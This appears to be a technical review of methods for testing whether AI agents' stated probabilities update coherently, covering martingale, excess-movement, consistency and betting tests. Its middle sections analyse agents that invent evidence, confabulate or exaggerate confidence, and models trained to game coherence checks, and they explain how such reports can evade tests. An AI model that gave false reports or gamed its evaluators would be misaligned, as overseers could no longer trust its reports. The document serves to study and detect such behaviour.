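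Samanta and colleagues compared the models' probabilities with exact ones using the total variation distance, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and 100 if they don't overlap at all.

| Model | Distance for the type of user | Distance for the predicted rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 61 | 28 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 45 | 53 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 61 | 37 |
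| Qwen, 32 billion | 47 | 66 |

The larger models were better at identifying the user, but their rating probabilities were further from the correct ones. Some error was unavoidable because the models were given only averages, while the exact calculation used the full spread of each type's ratings. That can't explain why the larger models' probabilities were less accurate than the smaller models', since both had the same information.

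These distances do not show the sign of any excess movement. The model's beliefs about the user and the rating could also each pass the tests but contradict each other. A tester can check for this without knowing outcomes by asking the model for the rating probabilities given each type of user, then averaging them, weighted by the model's probabilities for the types. The average should match the model's overall prediction.

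A third task used 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict. The models either read the facts in stages or received them in conversation with a simulated poster. In conversation, they gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault. The largest models showed this bias most strongly early on but reduced it as more facts arrived, while smaller ones tended to remain biased.

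The average-drift test would probably flag the larger models, because their belief that the poster was at fault starts too low and then rises. The test could therefore fail a model for correcting its mistake, yet it would pass a small model that stays biased to the end. The rise is also hard to interpret, because in the cases where readers blamed the poster, most of the damaging facts came late in the story. Comparing the two formats is more informative, because the underlying facts are the same in both at every stage.

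### Large updates that ignore the evidence

In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain studied two-player poker, where a player must infer the opponent's hidden cards from how the opponent bets. They collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B and compared them with two exact calculations, one using only the cards and the other also using the opponent's actions.

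The model's updates were three to six times too large and barely correlated with the correct updates (about 0.06). Its beliefs were slightly closer to the calculation that ignored the opponent's actions. Ilanyan and Jain can describe the model as showing inertia despite its large updates, because those updates did not bring it closer to the right answer.

A model that ignores the evidence could still pass the excess-movement test. Suppose its belief starts at 50% and moves 10 points up or down at random, four times. Its average movement is 0.04, and its uncertainty also falls by 0.04 on average, because beliefs further from 50% count as more certain. The changes are unpredictable, so the Martingale Score is also zero. If the claim is true half the time and the tester adds the outcomes, total movement rises to 0.33 against an initial uncertainty of 0.25, a ratio of 1.32.

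A test that doesn't use outcomes would detect the random changes only if they tended to reverse. That is likely over a long game, since a belief that moves in large steps soon reaches 0% or 100% and has to turn back. The excess would then be positive and the Martingale Score negative. But readout noise would produce the same result, and could also explain why the recorded updates were large and almost unrelated to the evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* gives some reason to suspect readout noise, because it found that models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule more closely than their stated ones.

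Ilanyan and Jain also report severe base-rate neglect. The model gave a 17% probability to the opponent holding a very weak hand, while the exact calculation gave 66%. In Augenblick and Rabin's model of four biases, base-rate neglect makes beliefs keep fluctuating. Here the term means ignoring how common weak hands are, and this error can occur even if the belief never changes.

If the model stayed at 17%, a test of its reports alone would find nothing wrong. If the tester added the opponent's actual cards and 66% of the hands were weak, the ratio would be about 3.3 and the average drift would be 49 points upward. The tester would need to include every hand, because the hands shown at the end of a game would be a biased sample. Players who fold do not normally show their cards, and they probably fold weak hands more often.

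### The evidence on weak signals

In a card experiment, Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* states that language models reproduce this pattern in card-drawing tasks, citing *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026). But that study uses sixteen questions from psychology experiments, an investment task and a forecasting task, and has no card-drawing task.

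The forecasting task is the most relevant to the claim. A model received a chart of 40 values from a random series and forecast later ones, then received the next value and forecast again, for five rounds. Each value equaled the previous one multiplied by a fixed fraction, called the persistence, plus a random shock. When persistence is low, the latest value is weak evidence about the next.

Bini and colleagues tested six models, all now old, and estimated the persistence that each one's forecasts implied. The smaller models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, overestimated persistence, especially when the true persistence was low, which amounts to overreacting to weak evidence. The larger models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were close to the true persistence when forecasting one step ahead.

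A tester could probably have found the smaller models' fault without knowing the true persistence or the outcomes. Suppose the persistence is 0.2 but a model behaves as if it were 0.5, and the latest value is 20 above average.

1. The model forecasts that the value two steps ahead will be 0.5 × 0.5 × 20, or 5 above average.
2. The next value is actually 4 above average, on average.
3. The model then revises its forecast for the same future value to 0.5 × 4, or 2 above average.

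Forecasts above the average would therefore tend to fall and those below it to rise, which gives a negative slope, as with a negative Martingale Score. The excess-movement test would also need the variance, because these forecasts are expected values. With a correct starting variance, excess movement should be positive.

For forecasts five steps ahead, even the larger models appeared to overestimate persistence. However, Bini and colleagues estimated persistence by taking a fifth root, which can turn a small forecast error into a large error in estimated persistence. For example, if the latest value is 20 above average and the true persistence is 0.2, the five-step forecast should be almost exactly average. A model with an implied persistence of 0.5 would be off by only about 0.6. Such a small predictable revision would be hard to detect.

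Unlike the card experiment, this task never varies the strength of evidence for a yes-or-no claim. The poker result may be closer to the human pattern. Ilanyan and Jain describe updates of nearly fixed size, which would be too large after weak evidence and too small after strong evidence. If the updates went in the right direction, excess movement would be positive after weak evidence and negative after strong evidence, and the two could cancel out in a test of the whole game.

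The order of evidence can matter too. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models play through a trial in three rounds. When strong evidence came first and weak evidence followed, the probability of a conviction fell sharply, even when the prompt told the models to use Bayes' rule. If the strong evidence had taken a belief above 50%, a consistent fall like this would give positive excess movement. A tester can also check for the fault directly by reordering the evidence, which should not change the final belief.

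### Forecasts and the news

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, used human forecasters as the reference because there is no exact answer for how much real news should change a forecast. They took yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, each with at least 100 forecasts. For each comment posted on a question, they searched for news from the preceding week and chose the article that best matched the comment. This gave 1,613 question-article pairs.

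Each model gave one forecast as of the day the question opened and another as of the day of the news, with the news in the prompt. The change between the two was then compared with the change in the crowd's forecast. Three of the models were small ones trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and the other three were similar models without that training.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often get the direction right but change their forecasts far too little. Their figures give only limited support to either claim. The best model matched the crowd's direction in 35% of cases, while choosing at random between up, down and no change would match in a third. When asked directly which way the forecast should move, the best model reached 49%, so the models may have understood the news better than their probabilities suggested.

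The comparison also makes it hard to judge the size of the changes. The crowd had seen everything that happened between the two dates, while the model usually saw one news item, so a smaller change by the model could be reasonable. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not report a change of 3 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues also transformed the crowd's probability before using it as the reference. Their formula leaves 50% unchanged but turns 90% into about 70% and 100% into about 73%, so a model that matched the crowd's actual probability could still appear to be wrong.

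Giving the models all the news since the question opened should have made the comparison fairer, but it made the two larger models worse.

| Reasoning model | Matched the crowd's direction with the latest news | Matched with all the news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 25.3% | 25.5% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 35.3% | 32.4% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 33.6% | 30.1% |

When given more news, the larger models more often changed their forecasts while the crowd's stayed the same. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models gave old and new items equal weight or lost track in the longer text. Adding the crowd's forecast to the prompt did not help either.

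If the models respond too little, excess movement should be negative and the Martingale Score positive. The unnecessary changes caused by extra news could have the opposite effect if later reports reverse them. The larger models, when asked directly for a direction, also became more likely to answer "up" when the crowd had stayed still. If their probabilities followed the same pattern, the average-drift test would detect it. Since these faults can offset one another, the signs of these measures for the whole dataset are uncertain.

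The data would be good for trying out the tests, because many questions come with several news items and could supply a belief path over weeks or months. The tester would have to ask for probabilities on a finer scale. The crowd's forecasts would need testing too, since an average can change too slowly.

### Keeping a written belief

Models have trouble with long lists of news, which suggests giving them less to reread. Kevin Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting Using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) proposes an agent that works this way. According to Yuan and colleagues, the agent keeps a structured written description of its current belief and updates it as evidence arrives, instead of adding each new document to the prompt.

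Their own results support the design only indirectly. They found that small models handled a growing pile of news badly, but did not test whether a written belief would have fixed this. An agent that starts from its previous belief has less opportunity to change its mind merely because it reread old evidence, which should reduce positive excess movement. But if it trusts the written belief too much, it will underreact to new evidence, and the excess will become negative. A mistake in the written belief could also persist for a long time without causing any movement, and an outcome-free test would not detect it.

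What an agent writes down about its beliefs affects how well it can revise them. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) distinguishes a belief's content from the amount of evidence behind it, using the same coin-toss formula as Samanta and colleagues. After one head in two tosses, the correct probability of another head is 50%, and it is also 50% after 50 heads in 100. One more head should raise the first probability to 60% but the second only to about 50.5%. An agent that recorded only "50%" could not tell these cases apart. If it always changed its forecast by the same amount, it would underreact when it had little evidence and overreact when it had a lot.

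## What false or invented reports can and cannot hide

The tests assume that an agent's reports reflect its beliefs, apart from random error. Three different problems can make an AI agent's reports misleading:

- An incoherent report states what the agent believes, but the agent has updated badly, for instance through base-rate neglect.
- A manipulated report serves somebody's purpose. An agent may exaggerate its confidence to keep a user happy, or an outsider may control which evidence the agent sees.
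- A confabulated report has nothing real behind it. A language model can make up a plausible probability, or describe a check it never ran, without intending to deceive anyone.

Incoherent updating usually produces the predictable changes that the tests look for, but manipulation and confabulation often don't.

### Four false reports

The table shows four ways to produce reports that have nothing to do with the evidence. The averages are taken over many runs.

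| Report | Example path | Average change per step | Average excess movement per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never changes | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Made up afresh each time | 0.6, 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Rises whatever happens | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| Coherent story about invented evidence | 0.5, 0.8, 0.94 | 0 | 0 |

A report that never changes leaves the tests with no changes to check, and its total movement is below the minimum of 3 required for the excess-movement test. This lack of movement is suspicious only to someone who knows that the agent saw evidence that should have changed its mind.

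An agent that makes up a new number for each report is easy to detect. If each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then on average movement is 1/6 per step and uncertainty does not fall. The Martingale Score is −1 because each number is independent of the one before. About 13 such changes are typically enough to exceed the strictest cutoff that Augenblick and Rabin proved for a single path.

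But the correction for readout noise that Akke and colleagues used on their chemistry agents would remove this trace completely, as it does for an agent that considers only its latest check. So a tester who suspects invented numbers should look at the uncorrected result too. An agent can also avoid detection by moving its last number up or down at random.

The average-drift test can detect steady reassurance, but not from a single run. A coherent agent that starts at 60% can reach 90% in as many as two thirds of runs if its belief falls to zero in the rest. The chance that its belief would rise from 60% to 90% on all of eight unrelated tasks is at most (2/3)⁸, or about 4%.

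To hide the drift, the agent would have to report some bad news. If it raises its report from 80% to 90% three quarters of the time, it must lower it to 50% the rest of the time. Such drops would defeat the purpose of reassuring the user. The agent could more easily report 90% at the start and never change it.

The agent with a coherent story claims to have run checks that are right 80% of the time. Its belief starts at 50%. It invents a favorable or an unfavorable result with equal probability, which moves its belief to 80% or 20%. It then invents a second result that agrees with the first 68% of the time, the rate at which real results would agree. Agreement moves its belief to about 94% or 6%, and disagreement returns it to 50%. Over the two steps, average movement and average uncertainty reduction are both 0.132.

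The tests would detect an agent that invented favorable results too often, but they cannot detect that the checks never happened. Adding the claims' outcomes to the belief paths can reveal this. If half the claims are true regardless of what the agent reported, normalized excess movement rises from 1 to 2.06 once the outcomes are added.

### Why a better test of the reports would not help

No test that uses only the reported numbers can close this gap. By Wilkinson and Ferro's theorem, reports with the martingale property are calibrated if the last report is also the correct probability of the event given all the reports.

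If a liar's method of producing reports has the martingale property, the reports match what an honest Bayesian would report about some event. Suppose that after the last report, someone tosses a weighted coin that lands heads with the probability given in that report. An honest Bayesian who knew the method and learned the reports one at a time would, after each one, give heads the probability just reported.

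A test that uses only the reported numbers must reject the liar and the honest agent equally often. If it wrongly rejects honest agents 5% of the time, it also catches these liars only 5% of the time, however many paths the tester collects. The tester can do better only by using other information, such as the evidence, the outcomes, the agent's actions or its answers to other questions.

### When someone else chooses the evidence

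An agent can also report its beliefs honestly while somebody manipulates them. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and will convict if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. A full investigation would lead to a conviction 30% of the time.

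The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three sevenths of the innocent. He must commit to it in advance and report the result whatever it is. The investigation incriminates 60% of defendants, half of whom are guilty, so the judge's belief in guilt rises to 50% and she convicts. In the other 40% of cases, her belief falls to zero.

The judge knows how the investigation works and updates perfectly. Her average belief stays at 30%, and her average movement and uncertainty reduction are both 0.06. Yet she convicts twice as many defendants as are guilty. As Kamenica and Gentzkow point out, Bayes' rule fixes the average of her later beliefs but not how they are distributed around it. The prosecutor exploits this by often raising her belief just high enough to convict.

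A naive agent, which ignores how someone chose its evidence, does drift. Suppose a vendor claims that its software is safe, which is true of 30% of such products. The vendor runs three checks, each right 80% of the time, and shows the agent one result, a favorable one if it has any. The naive agent treats that result as if the vendor had run only one check.

| Result shown | How often | Belief of an agent that knows how the vendor chooses | Belief of a naive agent |
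| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favorable | 64% | 47% | 63% |
| Unfavorable | 36% | 1% | 10% |
| Average | | 30% | 44% |

If the vendor runs three more checks and chooses again, the naive agent's average belief rises to 51%. A tester who suspects the vendor wants a high number can detect this drift over many products. But an agent that misjudged the reliability of honest checks could drift in the same way, so the drift doesn't prove anyone manipulated the evidence.

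### How an ignorant forecaster can pass tests that use outcomes

Outcomes would expose the agent that invents its evidence, but a forecaster who knows how the tester will use them can pass some tests without knowing anything about the subject. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a simple example. The tester compares a forecaster's average probability of rain with how often it rains. The forecaster says 50% on the first day, then follows a rule:

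- If the forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, say 100%.
- If they add up to more, say 0%.

The sum of the forecasts then never differs from the number of rainy days by more than one half. After 100 days, the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the frequency of rain, whatever the weather.

A calibration test is stricter, because it checks each stated probability separately. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass this test too by choosing forecasts partly at random. Any forecaster who doesn't randomize would fail on some sequence of weather.

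Their 2011 survey, *Calibration*, explains the proof as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature had to announce the probabilities it would use to choose the weather, the forecaster could repeat them and be calibrated. The minimax theorem, a result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, then implies that the forecaster can be calibrated without the announcement by using a randomized strategy.

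Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, used a similar argument to extend the result far beyond calibration. Suppose a test decides after a fixed amount of data and, whatever the true probabilities are, passes an expert who knows them at least 95% of the time. An ignorant forecaster can then also pass it at least 95% of the time.

Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, gives an example of a test that passes a forecaster who gave the observed data a higher probability than a fixed benchmark did. Ten coin tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. The forecaster starts with the benchmark's probabilities, picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible and spreads its probability over the others. The forecaster then fails only if the chosen sequence occurs. This strategy stops working if the tester accepts only certain kinds of forecast, such as those that give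 every toss the same chance of heads. Pomatto shows when such restrictions allow a tester to tell experts from impostors.

Outcomes can still be useful for checking an AI agent despite these results. The rain forecaster adjusts to each day's weather before forecasting the next, but an agent cannot do this if it must finish its reports on a hundred unrelated claims before learning any of the answers. Sandroni's theorem also does not guarantee that the agent can pass, because the tester assumes that the claims are unrelated and doesn't need to pass experts on every conceivable pattern of outcomes.

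A forecaster can also pass a calibration test without being accurate. Someone who always says 50%, for example, can be calibrated but doesn't separate likely events from unlikely ones at all. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, which measures this separation as well as calibration. Foster and Vohra caution in their survey that such scores are good for comparing two forecasters but can't show that either one knows the true probabilities.

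Olszewski and Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that rarely rejects the truth and uses only the data and forecasts so far, even if the tester has unlimited data. They also found tests that resist manipulation, but these require the forecaster to say in advance what they would predict after every possible series of events. People rarely provide such a complete theory, but a tester can get part of one from an AI agent by running copies of it on evidence that never occurred. The full method is less practical because it may take an extremely long time to reject an ignorant forecaster.

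### Whether actions reveal more than stated beliefs

Akke and colleagues found that the chemistry agents' stated beliefs broadly agreed with those inferred from their choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's choices reveal knowledge that its stated probability leaves out.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, then diagnoses 50 of them and clears the other 50. If 30% of each group have the disease, we learn nothing from the diagnoses beyond the stated 30%. If 45% of the diagnosed patients have it but only 15% of the cleared ones do, the model must have used information that the stated 30% did not reflect.

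Yamin and colleagues also require the model's choices to shift consistently with its stated beliefs. They don't need to know how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm, and they allow some randomness in its choices. They prove that a model that meets both conditions behaves exactly like some roughly rational decision-maker who really holds the stated beliefs.

The experiment covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. For each condition, the models saw 200 cases five times. They gave a probability in one conversation and made a decision in another, so neither answer could influence the other. For the decision, they could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

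The choices contained information about the true diagnosis beyond what the stated probabilities gave, in all 16 combinations of model and condition. The researchers measured this extra information by predicting the diagnosis from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the choice together.

| Model | Average reduction in prediction error from adding the choice |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |
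| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |

The averages for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning are not clearly different from zero. Choices clearly shifted with stated beliefs in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama on fever.

Extra information in the choices doesn't prove that a model is hiding something. The model may reason slightly differently in the two conversations and notice a symptom in one that it missed in the other. Readout noise has the same effect, because a choice based on the real belief adds information to a noisy report of it.

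A model can also pass while lying. If it always says 90% when it believes 70%, and distorts every other probability just as consistently, its reports still contain everything it knows, so its choices add no further information. A calibration check would expose the exaggeration, however. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could deceive the test. It could, for example, act as if it believed its false reports.

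The test would catch an agent that always says 70% but makes informed choices. But it needs the true diagnosis for every case, so it can't replace tests that work without outcomes. A tester could use it on past tasks with known answers to find out whether an agent's reports are generally worth testing.

### Asking related questions

A false report is harder to maintain if the agent must also answer related questions. For example, an agent that answers 70% to every question will say there is a 70% chance that a bug is in the parser and a 70% chance that it is somewhere else. A tester can detect this contradiction without knowing where the bug is.

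Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten such checks. One is the martingale property in a form that the tester can check all at once:

P(claim) = P(claim if E) × P(E) + P(claim if not E) × P(not E)

Suppose the debugging agent reports a 40% chance that the parser is at fault and a 54% chance that its next check will fail. It also reports that it would put the parser's chance of being at fault at 80% if the check failed and 10% if it passed. Weighted by the chance of each result, those two figures average about 48%, which contradicts the agent's current 40%. The tester can find this contradiction without running the check or waiting for the agent to update.

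The models in the study, including GPT-4o and o1-mini, are now old, and they often gave inconsistent forecasts. When o1-mini forecast an event and its opposite in separate queries, more than half of the pairs were at least as inconsistent as forecasts of 50% and 60%, which add up to 110% instead of 100%.

Consistency was also related to accuracy, but only for some checks. The most useful one compared the probability that two events both happen with the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Violations of this check had a correlation with forecasting error of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the martingale check, the figures were 0.20 and −0.11, though a different way of measuring violations raised the first to 0.77. Paleka and colleagues note that better models tend to be both more consistent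 and more accurate, which explains part of these correlations.

An agent can pass many of the checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that always answering 50% satisfies three of them, including the martingale check. It actually satisfies seven of the ten. It fails the check that was most closely related to accuracy. That check requires one answer to equal the product of two others, and 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

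Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, replace separate checks with one measure that covers every contradiction in a set of answers. They calculate the largest profit per dollar staked that a bookie could guarantee by betting against the model. This profit is zero exactly when a single set of probabilities fits all the answers.

The researchers divided a stock's possible next-day returns into four ranges. They had 15 models give probabilities for all 14 events that these ranges can form, such as a return in either of the two middle ranges, and repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date. In one case, a model gave the two middle ranges 40% and 38.33%, but gave 81.67% to a return in either of them. A bookie could buy bets on the separate ranges and sell one on the combination, for a guaranteed profit of 1.1 cents per dollar.

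The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models were usually more accurate.

GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence depended heavily on how the researchers asked the questions. An irrelevant remark in the prompt could raise it about tenfold, and asking about all 14 events in one query almost eliminated it. A tester who wants to catch invented numbers should therefore ask each question in a separate session, where the agent can't see its other answers and make the new one fit. Readout noise was not the main cause of the contradictions, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

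The method also works before anyone can know the outcome. Andrews and Sarkar used it on forecasts of returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found average profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents.

Asking more related questions makes a lie harder to keep up, but it cannot expose a false story that is complete and consistent, because a coherence test compares the answers with each other and not with reality. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

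### Training a model on the test

If a developer rewards a model for passing these tests, the result depends on how the reward treats individual runs. In the example with two fair coins, a coherent agent's excess movement averages zero, but it is 0.125 above or below zero in every run. If the developer penalizes the size of the excess in each run, the coherent agent always receives a penalty of 0.125. An agent that never moves from 25% receives no penalty, so the training teaches the model not to update.

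Adding the outcome to each path reverses this, because the unchanging agent's average penalty rises to 0.1875. Penalizing only the average excess over many runs also avoids punishing normal updates. Without outcomes, however, that penalty gives the model no incentive to report honestly rather than move its reports at random or invent a coherent story.

Rewarding consistency across questions has similar problems. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the bookie's profit as a training signal, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) also proposes a training objective based on Dutch books. In a similar experiment that involved no training, Paleka and colleagues used a program to ask GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjust its answers to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but not reliably on other checks, and they did not become reliably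 more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy a consistency measure without forecasting better. They suggest training it against an opponent that looks for questions it will answer inconsistently. This would make it harder for the model to pass by learning only a few known checks, but it could still learn to give false reports that are consistent with each other. A developer who knows how some of the predicted events turned out can also reward accuracy on those claims. Once a model has trained on a coherence test, passing that test is much weaker evidence that its reports are honest.

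## Testing a single long agent run

An operator watching an agent often has only one belief path to test and wants an answer before the run ends. A long run provides many reports, but readout noise also builds up and the tester has more ways to misread the path.

### Two hundred reports

In a constructed example, an agent starts a task by giving itself a 50% chance of finishing it. A tester asks for the estimate again after each of the next 200 steps, and the agent alternates between 40% and 60%.

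The first change adds 0.01 to movement, and each later one adds 0.2², or 0.04. At the 68th change, movement reaches 2.69, the cutoff that Augenblick and Rabin derived from their limit on the variance. It passes their stricter proven cutoff of 2.065 at the 53rd change and ends at 7.97. The tester can check these cutoffs after every step without causing extra false alarms, because movement never falls, so a path above a cutoff at any step will still be above it at the end.

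If the agent alternates between 45% and 55% instead, each change adds only 0.01. Movement after 200 steps is then 2.0, which is below both cutoffs, yet a coherent agent would almost never produce this path. A coherent belief of 45% can reach 55% in at most 45/55, or 82%, of cases, because otherwise its average later value would be above 45%. The same limit applies to each return, so the chance of 15 swings in a row is below 5%. The movement cutoffs are too high to catch this, but a tester who had named the two levels in advance could have rejected coherence after 15 swings.

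### How noise builds up

Small swings may also come from noise in the readings rather than from the agent. Independent readout noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points adds 0.005 to the average movement at each step, or 1.0 over 200 steps. A coherent path that starts at 50% has an average total movement of at most 0.25, however long it is. After 200 steps, the average recorded movement is therefore at least five times the true average. Noise alone would take the recorded average above 2.69 after 540 steps, or after 135 steps if the standard deviation were 10 points. These figures assume that the belief stays well away from 0% and 100%.

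Missing reports can distort the result even more. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state at each step its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. The software recorded 50% whenever the model left out the number or wrote it in the wrong format. That default is neutral for training but would ruin a movement test. If an agent stays at 90% and one report goes missing, the record drops to 50% and returns, which adds 0.32 to the measured movement. Nine such gaps in 200 reports would pass the 2.69 cutoff. In one test environment, a simulated online shop, the model wrote a readable confidence in only 8% of samples before training. A tester should leave gaps empty and compare the reports on either side.

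The simplest way to reduce noise is to ask the agent less often. With 20 readings instead of 200, noise adds only 0.1. But if the tester reads the alternating agent every tenth step, the agent gives the same answer each time and appears steady. Irregular gaps between readings would reveal some of the swings.

A tester can also take several readings at each step and average them. To keep the readings out of the agent's context, the tester can query a copy of the run and then discard the copy. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) similarly used a separate read-only query whose answer did not affect what the agent did or when it stopped.

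The lagged instrument that Akke and colleagues used for their chemistry agents needs no extra readings, but it can remove a real fault along with the noise. Taking two readings per step avoids this problem if the tester uses one to calculate the instrument, which is the belief's distance from one half, and the other to calculate the change in belief. The two readings' errors are unrelated, so noise does not shift the average product of the distance and the change, while a real swing appears in both readings.

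| Method | Readings in 200 steps | Average movement or excess added by noise | Effect on a real alternation between 40% and 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reading every step | 200 | 1.0 | Shows it |
| One reading every tenth step | 20 | 0.1 | Hides it |
| Average of ten readings every step | 2,000 | 0.1 | Shows it |
| One reading every step, lagged instrument | 200 | None | Makes it look like too little movement |
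| Two readings every step, used separately | 400 | None | Shows it |

None of these methods removes an error that persists across readings, such as a judge consistently overstating the agent's confidence.

### A test that the tester can check at every step

The Z test for many paths assumes that the tester decides in advance how much data to collect. If the tester checks Z after every step and stops as soon as it passes 1.96, chance will produce far more than 5% false alarms. In *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) simulated this problem with standard tests that compare two forecasters. When the user could stop at a convenient moment, tests at the 5% level gave false alarms up to 15% of the time.

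Betting avoids this problem. *Testing by betting* (Shafer, 2021) describes a skeptic who doubts a weather forecaster. The skeptic starts with $1, bets every day at the odds implied by the forecaster's probabilities, and never risks more than the money they currently have. If the $1 has become $1,000 after a year or two, that is convincing evidence against the forecaster, regardless of why the skeptic stopped that day.

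For an agent's belief path, the tester can bet on the next report without waiting for the outcome. Someone who suspects drift toward one half would bet on a rise when the belief is below 50% and on a fall when it is above. After each report,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + b × change toward one half)

where b is the size of the bet and a change away from one half counts as negative. This is a case of the general betting formula in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024), a study that tests which concepts matter to an opaque model's predictions. With b = 1, the tester's wealth grows by 20% each time the belief swings between 40% and 60%, and by 10% each time it swings between 45% and 55%. The tester rejects coherence when $1 has become $20.

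| Agent's reports | Movement passes 2.69 | Wealth passes $20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% and 60% | 68th change | 18th change |
| 45% and 55% | Not within 200 changes | 33rd change |

The false alarm rate is at most 5%, however often the tester looks. The proof has three steps.

1. A coherent agent's next change averages zero given everything known, so every bet is fair. The tester's average wealth stays at $1.
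2. If the tester stops betting on reaching $20, the average is still $1, because stopping a series of fair bets cannot make it profitable.
3. Wealth is never negative. If more than 5% of coherent runs reached $20, those runs alone would push the average above 0.05 × $20, which is $1.

So at most 5% of coherent runs ever reach $20. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. It extends Markov's inequality from a single moment to the whole history of the bets.

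The tester doesn't need to know what evidence the agent might see. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that when a hypothesis allows many random processes, a tester may have to play a separate betting game against each one and count only the lowest wealth. Coherence allows an enormous range of processes, but the same bet is fair under all of them, so the tester can play a single game.

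The speed comes from reinvesting the winnings. Foster and Stine proved that the movement so far plus the remaining uncertainty is a martingale. For a path that starts at 50%, this sum starts at 0.25 and is never negative. Four times this sum is the wealth of a bettor who starts with $1 and doesn't increase the bets after winning. That bettor needs 120 changes to reach $20 against the agent that alternates between 40% and 60%, while the bettor who reinvests needs 18.

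### Choosing the bet and allowing for noise

A tester who bets on drift toward one half will lose money against an agent that becomes entrenched. The tester can hedge by putting 50 cents on drift toward one half and 50 cents on drift away from it. The combined bet is still fair. Against the agent that alternates between 40% and 60%, it reaches $20 at the 22nd change instead of the 18th. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces such mixtures back to Ville and warns against ever betting everything, because a bettor with no money left cannot profit from later evidence, however strong. With b = 1, the bet on drift toward one half can lose at most half of its current wealth at each change.

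Readout noise can also invalidate this test. Suppose a coherent agent learns nothing and its belief stays at 50%, but each reading is randomly 5 points too high or too low. Half of the recorded changes are then swings toward the other side, each of which earns the tester 10%, so the tester typically reaches $20 after about 64 changes.

Taking two readings at each step solves this as well. The tester uses one reading to settle the previous bet and choose the direction of the next, and the other as the next bet's starting point. Each bet then involves only new errors, which average zero regardless of what happened before.

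A test that can be stopped at any time usually has less power, as Henzi and Ziegel acknowledge, though in their case study of rain forecasts, betting and the standard tests led to the same conclusions. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) reports a result by Koning and van Meer that avoids this loss of power in some settings. Their method turns a test for a fixed amount of data into one that the tester can monitor continuously, by tracking the expected result of the final test given the data so far. This seems hard to apply to belief paths, because that expectation depends on what evidence the agent may still receive.

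### Confidence reports from real runs

In *Last Step Matters* (2026), Li, Yu and colleagues tested five models as agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. They used three sets of questions, allowed up to 80 tool calls per run, and collected a confidence report at every step. In one run printed in the paper, an agent looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador reported 70%, 65%, 60%, 55%, 85%, 90% and 95%. Movement is about 0.10 and uncertainty falls by 0.16. A tester who bet on drift toward 50% would end with 73 cents. Neither result is suspicious, despite the steady fall and sudden rise in the reports.

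Across all runs, mean confidence was 77% at the halfway point and 65% at the end, but only 31% of runs succeeded. The average drop from halfway confidence to the outcome was 46 points, but a test that used only the agents' reports would detect just 12 points of it.

Even those 12 points are uncertain. Li and colleagues also compared the final report with the average over the first 70% of the run. The final report was 15 points higher in correct runs and 6 points lower in incorrect ones. If 31% of runs are correct, these differences almost cancel out across all runs, so the size of the fall may depend on which reports and runs the averages include.

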